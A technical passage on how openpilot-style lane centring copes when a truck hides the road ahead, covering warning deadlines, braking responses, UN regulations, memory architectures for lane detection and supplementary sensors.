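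This alarm has to stay on until the road is visible again, because after 2 s of blockage openpilot's window contains only blocked frames, which may be perfectly consistent with one another. AD2's consistency detector has the same weakness. If the truck cuts in on a straight road before the bend comes into view, there may be no inconsistency to detect, because every frame so far has correctly shown a straight road.

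The simplest measure is a count of the seconds since the camera last had a good view. If the preview was P metres at that moment, the car's speed is v, the memory lasts W seconds and t seconds have passed, the software has

time left = min(P/v, W) − t

before it runs out of usable road. With a 60 m preview at 30 m/s and a two-second memory, this is 2 − t. With a 40 m preview, it is only 1.3 − t. The timer depends on a sound definition of a good view. If a seam in the asphalt passes for a lane line, the timer resets in the middle of the blockage. Requiring several good frames in a row before a reset makes this less likely.

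### A driver's 2.5 seconds

Such a warning is useful only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 m/s loses its view completely for longer than its memory lasts, then steers straight on in a bend of 1,000 m radius. The driver reacts in 2.5 s and corrects with 1 m/s² more lateral acceleration than the bend requires.

| Time after the truck cuts in | Event |
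|---|---|
| 0 s | The truck hides the road |
| 0.5 s | Last moment for a useful warning |
| 1.0 s | The car enters the bend and still steers correctly |
| 2.0 s | The last clear frame expires and the car steers straight on |
| 3.0 s | Last moment at which a correction can keep the car in its lane |
| 3.4 s | The side of the car crosses the line if nobody corrects |
| 4.5 s | The driver's correction begins if the warning came at 2.0 s |

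A warning at 2.0 s, when the memory runs out, comes 1.5 s too late. By the time the driver acts, the car is 2.8 m off course, and it drifts to more than 5 m before it starts to come back. In general, the latest useful warning comes at

memory + tolerable steering error − reaction time = 2.0 + 1.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 s

At 5 frames per second, the software would have to decide after two or three blocked frames. Almost every close cut-in lasts that long, so an urgent alert then would sound constantly in heavy traffic, and drivers would learn to ignore it. At 20 m/s, the car can steer wrongly for about 1.8 s, which moves the deadline to 1.3 s.

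These figures are optimistic. The driver may need longer than 2.5 s because the truck also blocks their view of the road. The driver may notice a line of trees or lamp posts curving away above the truck, or judge from the next lane where the road goes, but both take attention.

### What drivers and emergency brakes prevented in simulation

The safety-interventions study is the closest test of whether a driver can recover from an openpilot steering error. The researchers connected version 0.9.7 to the MetaDrive driving simulator and had the car approach slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios. They falsified the network's outputs by amounts taken from earlier attacks, but did not block the view or show the camera a real patch. They did 120 runs each with a false distance to the vehicle ahead, a false curvature, or both. Without any intervention, every run ended in a collision or a lane departure.

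The researchers then added automatic emergency braking (AEB) and a simulated driver that followed fixed rules. The driver waited 2.5 s after a lane departure warning, or after the car came within 0.5 m of a lane line, and then steered back to the middle. AEB braked harder as the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) shrank.

| Intervention | Accidents prevented, false distance | False curvature | Both |
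|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| AEB alone, fed the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB alone, with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

When AEB had its own sensor, it prevented every accident that a false distance would have caused. Even the full set of interventions prevented only about half of the accidents from steering errors. When only the driver intervened, the prevention rate for false curvature fell from 77.5 per cent with a reaction time of 1.0 s to 48.3 per cent with 2.5 s and 40 per cent with 3.5 s. The decline wasn't steady, as the rate was slightly higher with 3.0 s than with 2.5 s. With 120 runs per setting, differences of a few points can be chance, but the fall from 77.5 to 40 per cent is too large to be chance.

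AEB prevented some lane departures by accident. The faulty car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left its lane. In a blocked-view attack, if the truck and the car travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, so AEB does not brake when the car drifts out of its lane.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When both outputs were false, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but only 52 per cent with the other safeguards switched on. The researchers attribute the drop to AEB, which had priority over the driver. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver and the limits on commands, without AEB, prevented only 38 per cent.

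A real blockage could be harder for the driver than the simulation, because the simulated driver reacted to the distance from a lane line, and a truck may hide that line from the software that issues the warning. It could also be easier, because a real driver might take the wheel as soon as the truck cut in. The study's results are a reason not to rely on an automatic substitute for the driver. Its backup model, which received correct data from other sensors, prevented nearly all the forward collisions after a false distance, but the car then left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66 per cent of those runs.

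### From a wider gap to a full stop

Because the driver may be too slow to take over, the software has to gain time itself. Most ways of doing this involve braking, which creates a risk for the car behind. If the driver behind brakes identically but 2.5 s later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 2.5 s.

| Response at 30 m/s | Gap lost to the car behind | Effect in the 1,000 m bend |
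|---|---|---|
| Slow by 3 m/s to widen the gap | 7.5 m | Little at first, but a longer view after some seconds |
| Slow to 15 m/s | 37.5 m | A driver who gets the warning as the steering goes wrong can still stay in the lane |
| Stop in the lane | 75 m | The drift ends |

A driver 30 m behind can cope with the first response, but has to react sooner or brake harder to avoid a collision in the other two cases.

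**Widening the gap** is the gentlest response, but it is slow. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² until it is 3 m/s slower than the truck, holds that speed and then speeds up again takes about 10 s to open the gap from 10 m to 30 m. That is far too late for a bend 1 s away, so the software should start widening the gap after every close cut-in, whether or not it expects a bend.

**Slowing down** helps sooner, and the question is by how much. Wang and colleagues answer it for a different hidden danger, pedestrians behind a parked truck. For each position and speed, they use repeated simulations to estimate Ψ, the probability that the car gets through the next 10 s without a collision. While Ψ is above a chosen target, the car drives normally. Below it, the controller picks the acceleration closest to the normal one that satisfies

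dΨ/dt ≥ 0.2 · (target − Ψ)

The further Ψ falls below the target, the faster the car must restore it. In CARLA, starting 120 m away at 6 m/s with a target of 95 per cent, the car got through safely in 49 of 50 runs and took 23.5 s. A controller that braked by a fixed amount at any sign of hidden risk was just as safe but took 31.4 s. One that held its speed took 9.3 s but was safe in only 37 runs. One collision in 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of about 9 per cent, so the result does not by itself confirm that the car met the 95 per cent target.

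For lane centring, Ψ would be the probability of staying in the lane, given the speed, the remaining preview and how often such roads bend. The graded approach of slowing the car a little at first, and more if the blockage continues, is better than slowing at once to a speed at which even the slowest acceptable warning works. A designer without values for Ψ might choose such a speed, which in the 1,000 m bend is at most about 15 m/s if the driver gets the warning only as the steering goes wrong. But a car that halved its speed on a motorway after every cut-in would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

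Slowing down also tends to end the blockage. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² behind a truck that keeps its speed, the gap grows from 10 m to 30 m in 4.5 s. The car is then travelling at 21 m/s and can see 41 m ahead, or about 2 s of driving. An attacker could slow down too and keep the road hidden, but that would weaken the attack because a slower car takes longer to leave its lane.

**Holding a cautious path** covers the time until the view returns or the driver takes over. In an early version by Jiao and colleagues, when lane confidence fell below a threshold, the software moved each predicted lane line inwards by its uncertainty, which left a corridor that narrowed with distance. It then blended openpilot's own path with a path through the corridor, giving the corridor more weight as confidence fell. It also braked hard. A state cache kept the lane predictions from the last seven frames (0.35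 s), and the software used the one with the highest confidence.

In a closed-loop simulator at 20 m/s, the printed patch pushed the original openpilot 0.8 to 1.2 m off course and the modified version 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55 to 91 per cent depending on the patch. On recorded images from a straight motorway, the reduction was about 67 per cent, and the cache accounted for part of it.

The method would be much less effective against a truck, because after 0.35 s of blockage the cache holds only blocked frames. Each stored prediction covered about 100 m of road, enough for 5 s at that speed, but the software discarded it almost immediately. Current versions of openpilot also no longer plan their path from lane lines, so the corridor would have to influence the steering in some other way.

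If even the nearest lines are out of view, the software has to guess. If the car is in the 1,000 m bend, for example, the software can't tell whether the bend continues or the road straightens. Holding the full curvature follows the lane exactly if the bend continues, but takes the car over the line after 1.4 s if the road straightens. Holding half the curvature takes the car over the line after 2.0 s in either case. Moving sideways within the lane to see past the truck helps very little. With a gap of 10 m, moving 0.3 m to the left lengthens the visible left-hand line from about 14 m to 15 m and uses up a third of the margin on that side.

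Warning and handover need to be separate steps. A quiet message can appear after half a second of blockage, followed by sound or vibration if the nearest lines also disappear or the time left runs low. This reserves the urgent alert for cases where the steering error can grow without limit. The message should state that the road ahead is hidden, because a general request for attention doesn't explain what to look for.

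The software must also keep steering until the driver has control. If the steering motor stops applying torque in the middle of a bend, the front wheels tend to straighten and the car runs wide, so an abrupt handover can cause the failure it is meant to prevent.

**Stopping** is a last resort for when the driver does not respond. It puts the car behind at the greatest risk, especially in a bend, where other drivers may see the stationary car late. Slowing down usually brings the road back into view, so a blocked view alone is rarely a good reason to stop.

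### What UN rules require

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes separate rules for systems that a driver supervises and for those that drive by themselves for a time. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers supervised systems. The driver stays responsible throughout, and the system must remain controllable.

The manufacturer must declare the system's boundaries, the conditions within which it is designed to work, and the system must aim to detect them. When it detects that the car is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time". When it detects that the car has crossed one, it must notify the driver at once and end its assistance in a controllable way. If the system can't detect a declared boundary, the manufacturer must justify why the system is still safe. The regulation also forbids a sudden loss of steering support when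 the system reaches a boundary and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking, and it requires a strategy against rapid switching between active and stand-by, which a blockage detector could easily cause in dense traffic.

The regulation is less clear about how to classify a truck that hides the road. It names sensor blockage as an example of a failure that the system must detect, but a camera behind a truck has not failed. The guidance on boundaries lists lane markings, road geometry, weather and other road users, but not a vehicle that hides the lane. Within the declared boundaries, the system must still prevent the car from unintentionally crossing a lane marking, up to a lateral acceleration that the manufacturer specifies. On a plain reading, the manufacturer must therefore either declare a blocked view as a boundary or build a system that can cope with it.

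A warning about lost lane information has no fixed deadline in seconds. The detailed timings concern inattentive drivers. A driver can look away for 5 s before the first request to watch the road, and the system must make the request more insistent within another 3 s. In the example above, the car crosses the line 3.4 s after the truck cuts in, before the first request is due.

The approval tests are close to a blocked-view test, but not quite one. In one of them, the car travels at 120 km/h and another vehicle cuts in at 70 km/h, finishing its lane change when the time to collision is 1.5 s. The gap is then about 21 m, but the test checks whether the car avoids a collision. Separate tests check lane keeping in bends, including an S-bend, and with only one lane marking if the system is designed for that. Authorities may add their own tests, so they could combine a cut-in with the start of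 a bend. For safety, the vehicle that cuts in can be a soft dummy that meets ISO 19206-3, though a dummy car blocks less of the view than a truck. A base test needs only two successful runs, which alone are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but the manufacturer must also supply further evidence.

These rules are changing. In May 2026, a UN working party considered new wording for the paragraphs on boundary detection and steering support, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The responsible UN committee adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 171 the following month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that, during the drafting, Norway's representative objected that the extended provisions for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres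 started by the system could bring supervised systems too close to automated ones. Drivers with their hands off the wheel have to find it before they can correct a drift. Anyone assessing a car will need to know which version of the regulation it was approved under.

The requirements for automated lane keeping are much stricter. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. The system has to manage every situation, including failures. It must continuously check the range of its sensors, and its maximum operating speed depends on their capability and the surroundings. It must ask the driver to take over when any of several listed events occurs, including missing lane markings. If the driver doesn't take over, the system must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. A manufacturer can't count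 on a driver to correct the steering within 2.5 s, so the car has to get through the blockage safely on its own.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185, followed in June 2026. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, it requires manufacturers to provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk and to monitor its performance continuously. The official in charge expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

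Regulations 171 and 157 apply to vehicle types that a manufacturer submits for approval, so the approval does not assess a comma device that an owner installs later. The United States does not require government approval of a vehicle type before sale, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards, as it is doing with comma's devices.

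## What a longer memory would need

The software can only store the stretch of road that the camera has already seen. A longer memory therefore helps until the car reaches the end of that stretch. After that, the software needs another source of information about the road.

### How long an old view stays useful

As explained earlier, a preview of P metres lasts P/v seconds at a speed of v. The controller can't use all of that time, because steering commands take effect late and it needs some road ahead of the car. If it looks τ seconds ahead, a view that is t seconds old is good enough as long as

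t ≤ P/v − τ

A 100 m preview lasts 3.3 s at 30 m/s and 20 s at 5 m/s, before subtracting the look-ahead. The table uses a look-ahead of 0.3 s, the lateral delay assumed in earlier examples. If the controller aims at a point 1 s ahead, the preview in every row is 0.7 s shorter.

| Speed | 100 m of road lasts | Less 0.3 s of look-ahead | Frames needed at 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 20 s | 19.7 s | 99 |
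| 10 m/s | 10 s | 9.7 s | 49 |
| 20 m/s | 5 s | 4.7 s | 24 |
| 30 m/s | 3.3 s | 3.0 s | 16 |

In traffic, the camera often sees less than 100 m of road ahead before its view is blocked. If the car was already following another truck at 40 m, the camera could see the lane lines only up to 55 m ahead, a distance the car covers in 1.8 s at 30 m/s. openpilot's two-second window is already longer than that. At this speed, a longer window helps only if the camera could see more than 69 m ahead. At 5 m/s, it helps if the camera could see at least 11.5 m ahead. If it could see 100 m at that speed, the present window discards the last clear frame while 90 m of the road in that frame still lies ahead.

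The largest gains are therefore in slow traffic, but even a slow car can leave its lane quickly on a tight bend. If the bend has a radius of 50 m and the car drives straight ahead, it uses up its 0.9 m margin after 9.5 m, which takes 1.9 s at 5 m/s.

At motorway speed, an attacker who hides the road for 4 s can outlast any memory of the current drive. Raising the usable memory from 2 to 3 s still helps because, with a 100 m preview, it moves the latest useful warning to the driver from 0.5 to 1.5 s after the cut-in. The car can also make the remembered road last longer by slowing down. If it brakes at 2 m/s² from 30 m/s, 100 m lasts 3.8 s, and the widening gap to the truck brings some of the lane line back into view. Memory and gentle braking together can get the car through a blockage that neither could handle alone, unless the truck slows down too.

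### Five ways to store the road

The table compares openpilot's method, which stores features every 0.2 s, with four alternatives. In each case, the car has to rely on its memory of the road for 100 m.

| Design | Entries at 30 m/s | Entries at 5 m/s | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features every 0.2 s | 16 | 99 | Computing, slow clearing of blocked frames |
| Features every 1 s | 4 | 20 | May miss the last clear view |
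| Recurrent state | 1 | 1 | Has to learn what to retain |
| Features every 5 m | 20 | 20 | Needs measured distance |
| Lane map | 1 | 1 | Needs measured distance and heading |

Adding frames is the simplest change. Storage is not an obstacle, because 99 frames fit into 9 kilobytes at the 700 bits per frame that openpilot 0.9.0 allowed. Computation is more of a problem, because a transformer usually compares every entry with all entries, including itself, so ten frames need 100 comparisons, 16 need 256 and 99 need 9,801. A longer window also keeps blocked frames in memory for longer. With a 20 s window, some remain for 20 s after a one-second blockage ends.

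Sparser sampling limits the number of entries but can lose the best view. A model might use the current frame and frames 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 s old. After 1.7 s of blockage at 30 m/s, the only clear frame it uses is 3.2 s old, and only 4 m of the 100 m of road in that frame is still ahead. The last frame before the blockage would still show 49 m of the road ahead. Keeping that frame whatever its age would solve the problem, but the software would then have to recognise when the blockage began.

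A recurrent state takes the same compute per frame however far back it reaches, but training it to retain the right things is difficult. To keep half of an old entry for 3 s at 5 frames per second, a GRU has to hold its gate at about 0.045. For 20 s, the gate has to stay at about 0.007 and then open promptly when the view returns. A model may never learn this from short training sequences. Winje, Wintel and colleagues added a recurrent memory to TransFuser++ in *Selective Temporal Fusion using Recurrent Attention for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and trained it on sequences of five steps that covered 2 s. Such training does not reward a model for retaining a view of the road for longer than 2 s.

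Storing features by distance works better on a road than storing them by time, because a stationary car keeps its last clear view indefinitely. If the software stores features every 5 m, 20 entries cover 100 m at any speed. The software discards the last clear entry after 100 m of blocked driving, when the car reaches the end of the road shown in that entry.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera*, built a queue of this kind for a car that follows another vehicle. The software adds an image to the queue each time it estimates that the vehicle ahead has moved a set distance. It then picks images spaced evenly over the gap between the two vehicles and drops the oldest ones when the queue spans more than that gap. To estimate the other vehicle's speed, it uses a separate selection of images at fixed time intervals.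 A lane-centring system would likewise need images spaced by distance to track the road and images spaced by time to track the traffic.

A lane map goes a step further and stores the shape of the road itself, as points along the lane lines. At every frame, the software moves the points to allow for the car's own motion. If the car has travelled a metres and turned left by an angle θ, a point x metres ahead and y metres to the left moves to

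x′ = (x − a) · cos θ + y · sin θ

y′ = −(x − a) · sin θ + y · cos θ

For short steps, this is accurate to a few centimetres. In a left-hand bend of 1,000 m radius at 30 m/s, a point that starts 60 m ahead and 1.80 m to the left will be 54 m ahead and about 1.5 m to the left after 0.2 s. Storing and moving a few hundred such points takes almost no memory or computation. However, openpilot would need a new way to use them because it no longer steers by lane lines.

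The map's accuracy depends on the measured motion, which has to come from other sensors. If the measured heading drifts by ω radians per second, the sideways error after t seconds at speed v is ½vωt². By the end of a remembered road of length P, the error reaches ωP²/(2v), so it is larger at low speed. Over 100 m, a drift of 0.1 degrees per second causes an error of 0.3 m at 30 m/s but 1.7 m at 5 m/s, because the slower car takes six times as long to cover the same distance. In an ordinary partial blockage, the nearest stretch of lane line can correct most of this error, and the map only has to supply the shape of the road further ahead.

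Measured speeds give some idea of the computing delay. Zhang and colleagues timed SIGMA-Lane and two other video lane detectors on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. LaneTCA, which uses attention to combine a window of frames, took about 35 milliseconds per frame. OMR and SIGMA-Lane, which pass a memory from frame to frame, took 7 and 10 milliseconds. OMR was the fastest even though it needed about twice as many calculations as either of the others, so the number of calculations was a poor guide to speed. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 1 m in 35 milliseconds, far less than the 9 m it covers during a lateral delay of 0.3 s, but a car's computer would be slower than the RTX 4090.

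### Keeping the truck out of the memory

A longer memory is of little use if the blocked frames spoil it. SIGMA-Lane addresses this by controlling what enters the memory at each point of the image. A separate network, SegFormer-B5, first marks the obstacles. The mark m runs from 0 for a visible place to 1 for a hidden one. An input gate then weakens each new observation x before it reaches the stored state h:

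hₜ = A · hₜ₋₁ + B · (1 − mₜ) · xₜ

Where a truck hides the road, 1 − m is close to 0, so almost nothing new enters the memory. Beside the truck, where the nearest lane lines are still visible, the memory updates as usual. A gate that accepted or rejected whole frames would have to either discard those lines or store the truck along with them.

In the earlier example of state contamination, the error reached 0.65 after ten blocked frames. If a gate lets through only a tenth of each false observation, the error reaches only 0.065.

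The old view fades even when the input gate is closed, because A still multiplies the stored state at every frame. If A were 0.9 throughout, about 19 per cent of the old state would remain after 16 frames. The network can learn a slower decay, but for long blockages a designer would also want to freeze the stored state, as a GRU can by holding its gate near 0.

An output gate limits a second source of false information. Networks of this type normally add the current features back to the result after reading from memory, which would reintroduce the truck's features. In hidden areas, SIGMA-Lane multiplies the current features by a factor that starts at about 0.2 and changes during training.

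The gates account for most of the improvement in missed lanes. On VIL-100, a set of driving videos, the rate of missed lanes was 0.084 without gates, 0.045 with the input gate alone, 0.053 with the output gate alone and 0.032 with both. Adding all the other components lowered it only slightly further, to 0.030.

The earlier contamination test supports the same conclusion, because corrupting the memory did far more damage without the gates. But even before the corruption, the version without gates missed more lanes than OMR on the same data, with a miss rate of 0.236 against 0.162. OMR also receives the obstacle marks as an extra input. OMR's advantage over the best existing detector was therefore much smaller than the comparison with the ungated version suggests, and was mainly a small gain in overlap in moderately and heavily hidden frames.

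The obstacle marks don't have to be exact. Enlarging the marked areas slightly, or erasing a fifth of the marked pixels, changed the main accuracy scores by less than 0.002. If the obstacle network missed a whole truck, the gate would stay open, and the researchers don't report a test of that case. The obstacle network, SegFormer-B5, also adds more than 80 million parameters, so the 4 million listed for SIGMA-Lane in the comparison can't include it.

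SIGMA-Lane shows how to protect a memory, but its own memory holds only eight frames, which would be 1.6 s at openpilot's rate. Its gates also work on features that still have a position in the image. openpilot condenses each frame into a single list of numbers, so a similar gate would probably have to act inside the image network, before that step.

### Memories of traffic, plans and earlier drives

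SIGMA-Lane's tests measure memory for lane lines. Other work on memory in driving concerns different things, and the results carry over only in part.

BeyondSight is a model that remembers road users. One part predicts the new position of each known vehicle or pedestrian without using the new image, another updates the position from the image, and a third keeps whichever version has the higher confidence. The memory barely slowed the model, which ran at 6.0 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, compared with 6.1 without it.

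The memory became much less reliable with time, as Papais and colleagues found:

| Time hidden | Share of hidden road users the model kept | Share of its hidden road users that matched no real one |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 s | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 s | 35% | 98% |

A memory of lanes should stay accurate longer than a memory of pedestrians, because a hidden pedestrian can stop or turn while the road stays where it is. BeyondSight provides no direct evidence of this. Its object memory made little difference to how well it detected road geometry. The score for lane dividers fell from 57.0 to 56.2, and the score for road boundaries rose from 58.4 to 59.1.

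In *MomADv2*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a memory of the car's own plans. Their model stores its recent candidate paths and reuses one only if it matches the current driving command (left, straight or right), comes from the same continuous drive and resembles a current candidate. Older and less similar plans count for less, and the model limits how much the memory can change the current plan. The model stores its plans before the memory has altered them, so that it doesn't later treat a correction as evidence for that same correction.

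On recorded drives, the planned paths led to a collision in 0.92 per cent of cases with no memory. Merging in the model's old plans without filtering raised that to 1.01 per cent, while using all the filters lowered it to 0.76 per cent. In a separate test on NAVSIM, the score out of 100 was 88.2 with one stored state, 89.9 with four and 87.7 with eight. NAVSIM normally supplies only four frames of history, which may partly explain the lower score with eight.

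The similarity filter could do harm when the lane is hidden. If the blocked frames make the road look straight but the stored plans correctly follow a bend, the filter reduces the influence of those plans because they disagree with the frames. A lane memory should weight an old view by whether the road was visible at the time, rather than by how well it matches the latest frame.

*Driving on Memory* is about road layout, and the preview limit does not apply to its memory because the views come from earlier drives. Löwens and colleagues stored image features with the position and heading at which a car had recorded them. Their model retrieves at most ten of these memories from within 20 m of its current position, accounts for how each viewpoint differs from its own, and uses them in place of camera images. The table compares the same basic planner with its cameras, with remembered routes,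 and with neither, and all scores are out of 100.

| Test | Cameras | Remembered routes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, overall | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, staying on drivable road | 98.9 | 98.5 | 85.6 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added vehicles | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, closed-loop | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

The second row is the most relevant to lane centring. Over the 4 s that NAVSIM covers, remembered routes kept the planned path on the road almost as well as cameras did. The losses came mainly where the car had to react to other road users. With added vehicles, the model with remembered routes did worse than the one without any view, although this comparison is based on only 21 tests.

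A car behind a truck has more information than this model, because its cameras still show the truck and much of the nearby traffic, so remembered routes would only have to supply the hidden road. But they work only where a car has driven before, and the software has to know the car's position and heading. Löwens and colleagues found that the method remained useful at the accuracy of consumer-grade positioning. Staying within a 3.6 m lane is a stricter requirement than scoring well on NAVSIM, so that result doesn't establish whether the positioning is accurate enough to keep a car in its lane.

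### How history can make driving worse

Human drivers rarely change their steering abruptly, so the last movement predicts the next one well. A model that learns to imitate them can score well on recordings by continuing whatever the car was just doing, but it fails on the road when the situation changes. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the model treats a consequence of past decisions as a reason for the next.

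The vehicle-following study by Zhang and colleagues explains how this can happen even if the model receives no record of past steering. The network projects each image onto a view from above, then shifts the older views into the car's current position. But it tends to produce similar features at the same places whatever the image shows. Once shifted, these features form a trail that shows the car's past motion, and the network can learn to extend the trail instead of responding to the vehicle ahead.

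The researchers responded by adding a mask that passes on only features of the vehicle ahead. The finished system drove a real car along a 1.5 km route with curves, junctions and a roundabout, behind a vehicle travelling at less than 6 m/s. The average sideways error was 0.14 m and the largest was 0.42 m. A comparison system, trained in separate stages, averaged 0.25 m. No test removed only the mask, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

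This mask would not suit lane centring, because it discards lane lines and kerbs along with everything else. The study is still useful because its car followed the path that the vehicle ahead had taken, rather than aiming at the vehicle's present position. If a truck wanders 0.2 m within its lane, following its path puts the car only 0.2 m off centre and avoids the exaggerated steering that comes from aiming at a close truck. A memory of the truck's path could therefore guide the car briefly in slow traffic, as long as the truck stays in its lane.

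Winje and colleagues saw possible signs of the same confusion in their recurrent model. Unlike the version without memory, it sometimes remained stationary after a full stop. It also consistently attended to its own speed. When the view is blocked, a tendency to repeat the last movement would be hard to spot because it causes an error only where the curvature changes.

Memory can also delay a correct reaction, which was one of comma's reasons for dropping its GRU. It can preserve errors too, as the contamination test on SIGMA-Lane and attacks on object detectors show.

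Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, added faint, specially computed noise to the images fed to a detector that takes in four frames at once. With noise in all four frames, average precision in detecting cars fell from 74.8 to 2.1 per cent. Noise in only the oldest frame did the least damage. Even when the researchers designed the noise for that frame, precision was still 58.5 per cent. Each additional disturbed frame in the history strengthened the attack.

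The same experiments also give a reason to use a longer history. On another dataset, detectors using two, three and four frames scored 52.2, 63.1 and 73.2 per cent without an attack, and the attack weakened as the number of frames increased.

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, isolated the effect of earlier images more directly. They inserted computer-generated traffic cones into recorded drives and changed the cones' colours so that BEVFormer, a camera-based detector with a recurrent memory, would overlook them. BEVFormer gave an ordinary cone a confidence score of 0.79. The score was 0.24 when the current image contained the altered cone and all earlier images contained the ordinary one. It fell to 0.10 when the earlier images also contained the altered cone, although the current image was the same. Clean earlier images gave some protection, but most of the damage came from the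 current image. The researchers have not yet tested a physical cone.

Both attacks concern objects rather than lanes, and both need full knowledge of the network to compute the pattern. A plain truck carries no such pattern, but it occupies the most recent frames. Those frames had the most influence in the four-frame detector, and a lane memory that weights its frames the same way would be most vulnerable to what appears in them.

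### Making history safe to use

Gates address retained errors, but they depend on recognising what hides the road, which takes some care in dense traffic. If the gate excludes every area near a vehicle, the memory may receive nothing new for minutes and still hold the shape of a road the car left long ago.

The memory therefore also needs an expiry rule. The software should drop a stretch of road once the car has passed it or once the estimated error in its position becomes too large, rather than after a fixed number of seconds. With a heading drift of 0.1 degrees per second and an error limit of 0.3 m, the error reaches the limit after 3.4 s at 30 m/s and 8.3 s at 5 m/s. At the motorway speed of 30 m/s, the car covers a 100 m preview in about the same time. In slow traffic, the error reaches its limit before the car has covered the preview, so better motion measurement would extend the useful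 memory more than extra storage would.

A model can also learn when to forget. Attention normally has to distribute its full weight over the stored entries, even when none is relevant. Winje and colleagues added an empty entry that can absorb the excess weight. On Bench2Drive, the model scored 82.7 without memory, 81.5 with plain memory and 83.7 with memory and the empty entry. These differences are small, and overtaking got worse. The empty entry typically took 50 to 80 per cent of the attention, so in those scenes the model made little use of its memory. If a model learns when to forget mainly from clear traffic, it may discard lane information just before that information is needed.

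Motion alignment is harder to judge, because old views are useless for steering unless the software shifts them, but the shift can reveal the car's past movement. SIGMA-Lane shifts its features, obstacle marks and lane marks together, so that each gate stays over the right part of the image. This raised the overlap with the true lanes from 0.787 to 0.794, but also raised the rate of missed lanes from 0.032 to 0.035. The two-dimensional shift is only an approximation over short distances. A lane map should reveal less about the car's past movement than shifted features, because it passes on the shape of the road ahead without the earlier views.

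A longer memory helps only if the model learns to use it. In the clearest example, Papais and colleagues trained BeyondSight with the standard labels, which leave out fully hidden road users, and its new memory components detected none of them. With labels for hidden road users, the same components raised the detection score from 0.021 to 0.194.

For a hidden road, such labels are much easier to obtain. The recorded car drives over the hidden stretch a few seconds later, so the recording already contains its true shape. Engineers could insert moving trucks into recorded images for 0.5 to 4 s and keep the recorded path as the correct answer. Many of these blockages should cover the start or end of a bend, where repeating the last curvature gives the wrong result. The model should learn to report high uncertainty where the path runs beyond the road visible in earlier frames, because otherwise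 it will learn to guess.

The inserted trucks should also vary widely. Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained their detector on attacked images, and it became robust mainly to the kind of attack used in training. Training with printed-style patches raised its score under a patch attack from 6.2 to 61.9 per cent, but it scored only 27.7 per cent under faint noise. Training with noise gave 71.9 per cent under noise and 3.5 per cent under patches. A model trained only on white box trailers could fail in the same way behind a tanker or a car transporter. Such training can also reduce performance in normal conditions. On clean images, the detector trained with patches lost about 8 percentage points on one dataset and nothing on the other.

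## What other sensors and maps can supply

Remembered camera images can guide the car only as far as the road the camera has already seen. To do better, a system needs a sensor with a view past the truck, a way to measure the car's own movement, or a map of the road from an earlier survey.

### What each sensor can measure behind a truck

**Radar** measures the distance and speed of the truck itself, but it normally can't detect painted lines. Car radars reduce each scan to a sparse set of reflections, which most systems use only to track moving objects. *Road Boundary Estimation Using Sparse Automotive Radar Inputs* (Kingery and Song, 2023) estimates the road's edges from these reflections. It fits a circular arc or a straight line to the reflections on each side, ignores those that don't fit, and adjusts the result for the car's movement between scans. The mean error was at most 11 cm.

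Road edges are useful because they are further to the side than the lane lines. By the line-of-sight rule, when a truck is 10 m away, a barrier 5 m to the side stays in view up to 38 m ahead, compared with 14 m for the lane line. But a single arc fits poorly where a straight road turns into a bend, which is where a blockage is most dangerous. If the bend begins 30 m ahead, only about 8 m of curved barrier is in view, and it curves away from a straight line by less than 4 cm.

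Reflectors on the road surface could make the lane visible to radar. *A Metalens-based Bicycle Safety Reflector for Autonomous Vehicle Radars* (2026) reviews several designs. One covered an angle of only 3.5 degrees, and another covered 30 degrees but only up to 25 m, a distance a car travels in 0.8 s at 30 m/s. A truck would also hide any reflectors beyond it.

Lidar can often pick out lane paint because the paint reflects laser light more strongly than asphalt. If the lidar sits next to the front camera, though, a truck ahead hides the same stretch of line from both. Moving a sensor sideways helps more than changing its type. A forward-facing camera in the left wing mirror, 1 m from the middle of the car, can see the left-hand line up to 27 m ahead when the truck is 10 m away. If the truck moves 0.3 m to the left, that distance falls to 13 m, but a camera in the right-hand mirror can then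 see almost the whole right-hand line.

**Side and rear cameras** can still see the lines next to the car and behind it. In *Cyclops*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) fitted model trucks with downward-facing side cameras to measure how far they strayed from the lane. In a car, such cameras could limit drift as a visible line beside the truck would. A rear camera also shows the curvature of the road just driven, which helps in the middle of a bend but not at its start.

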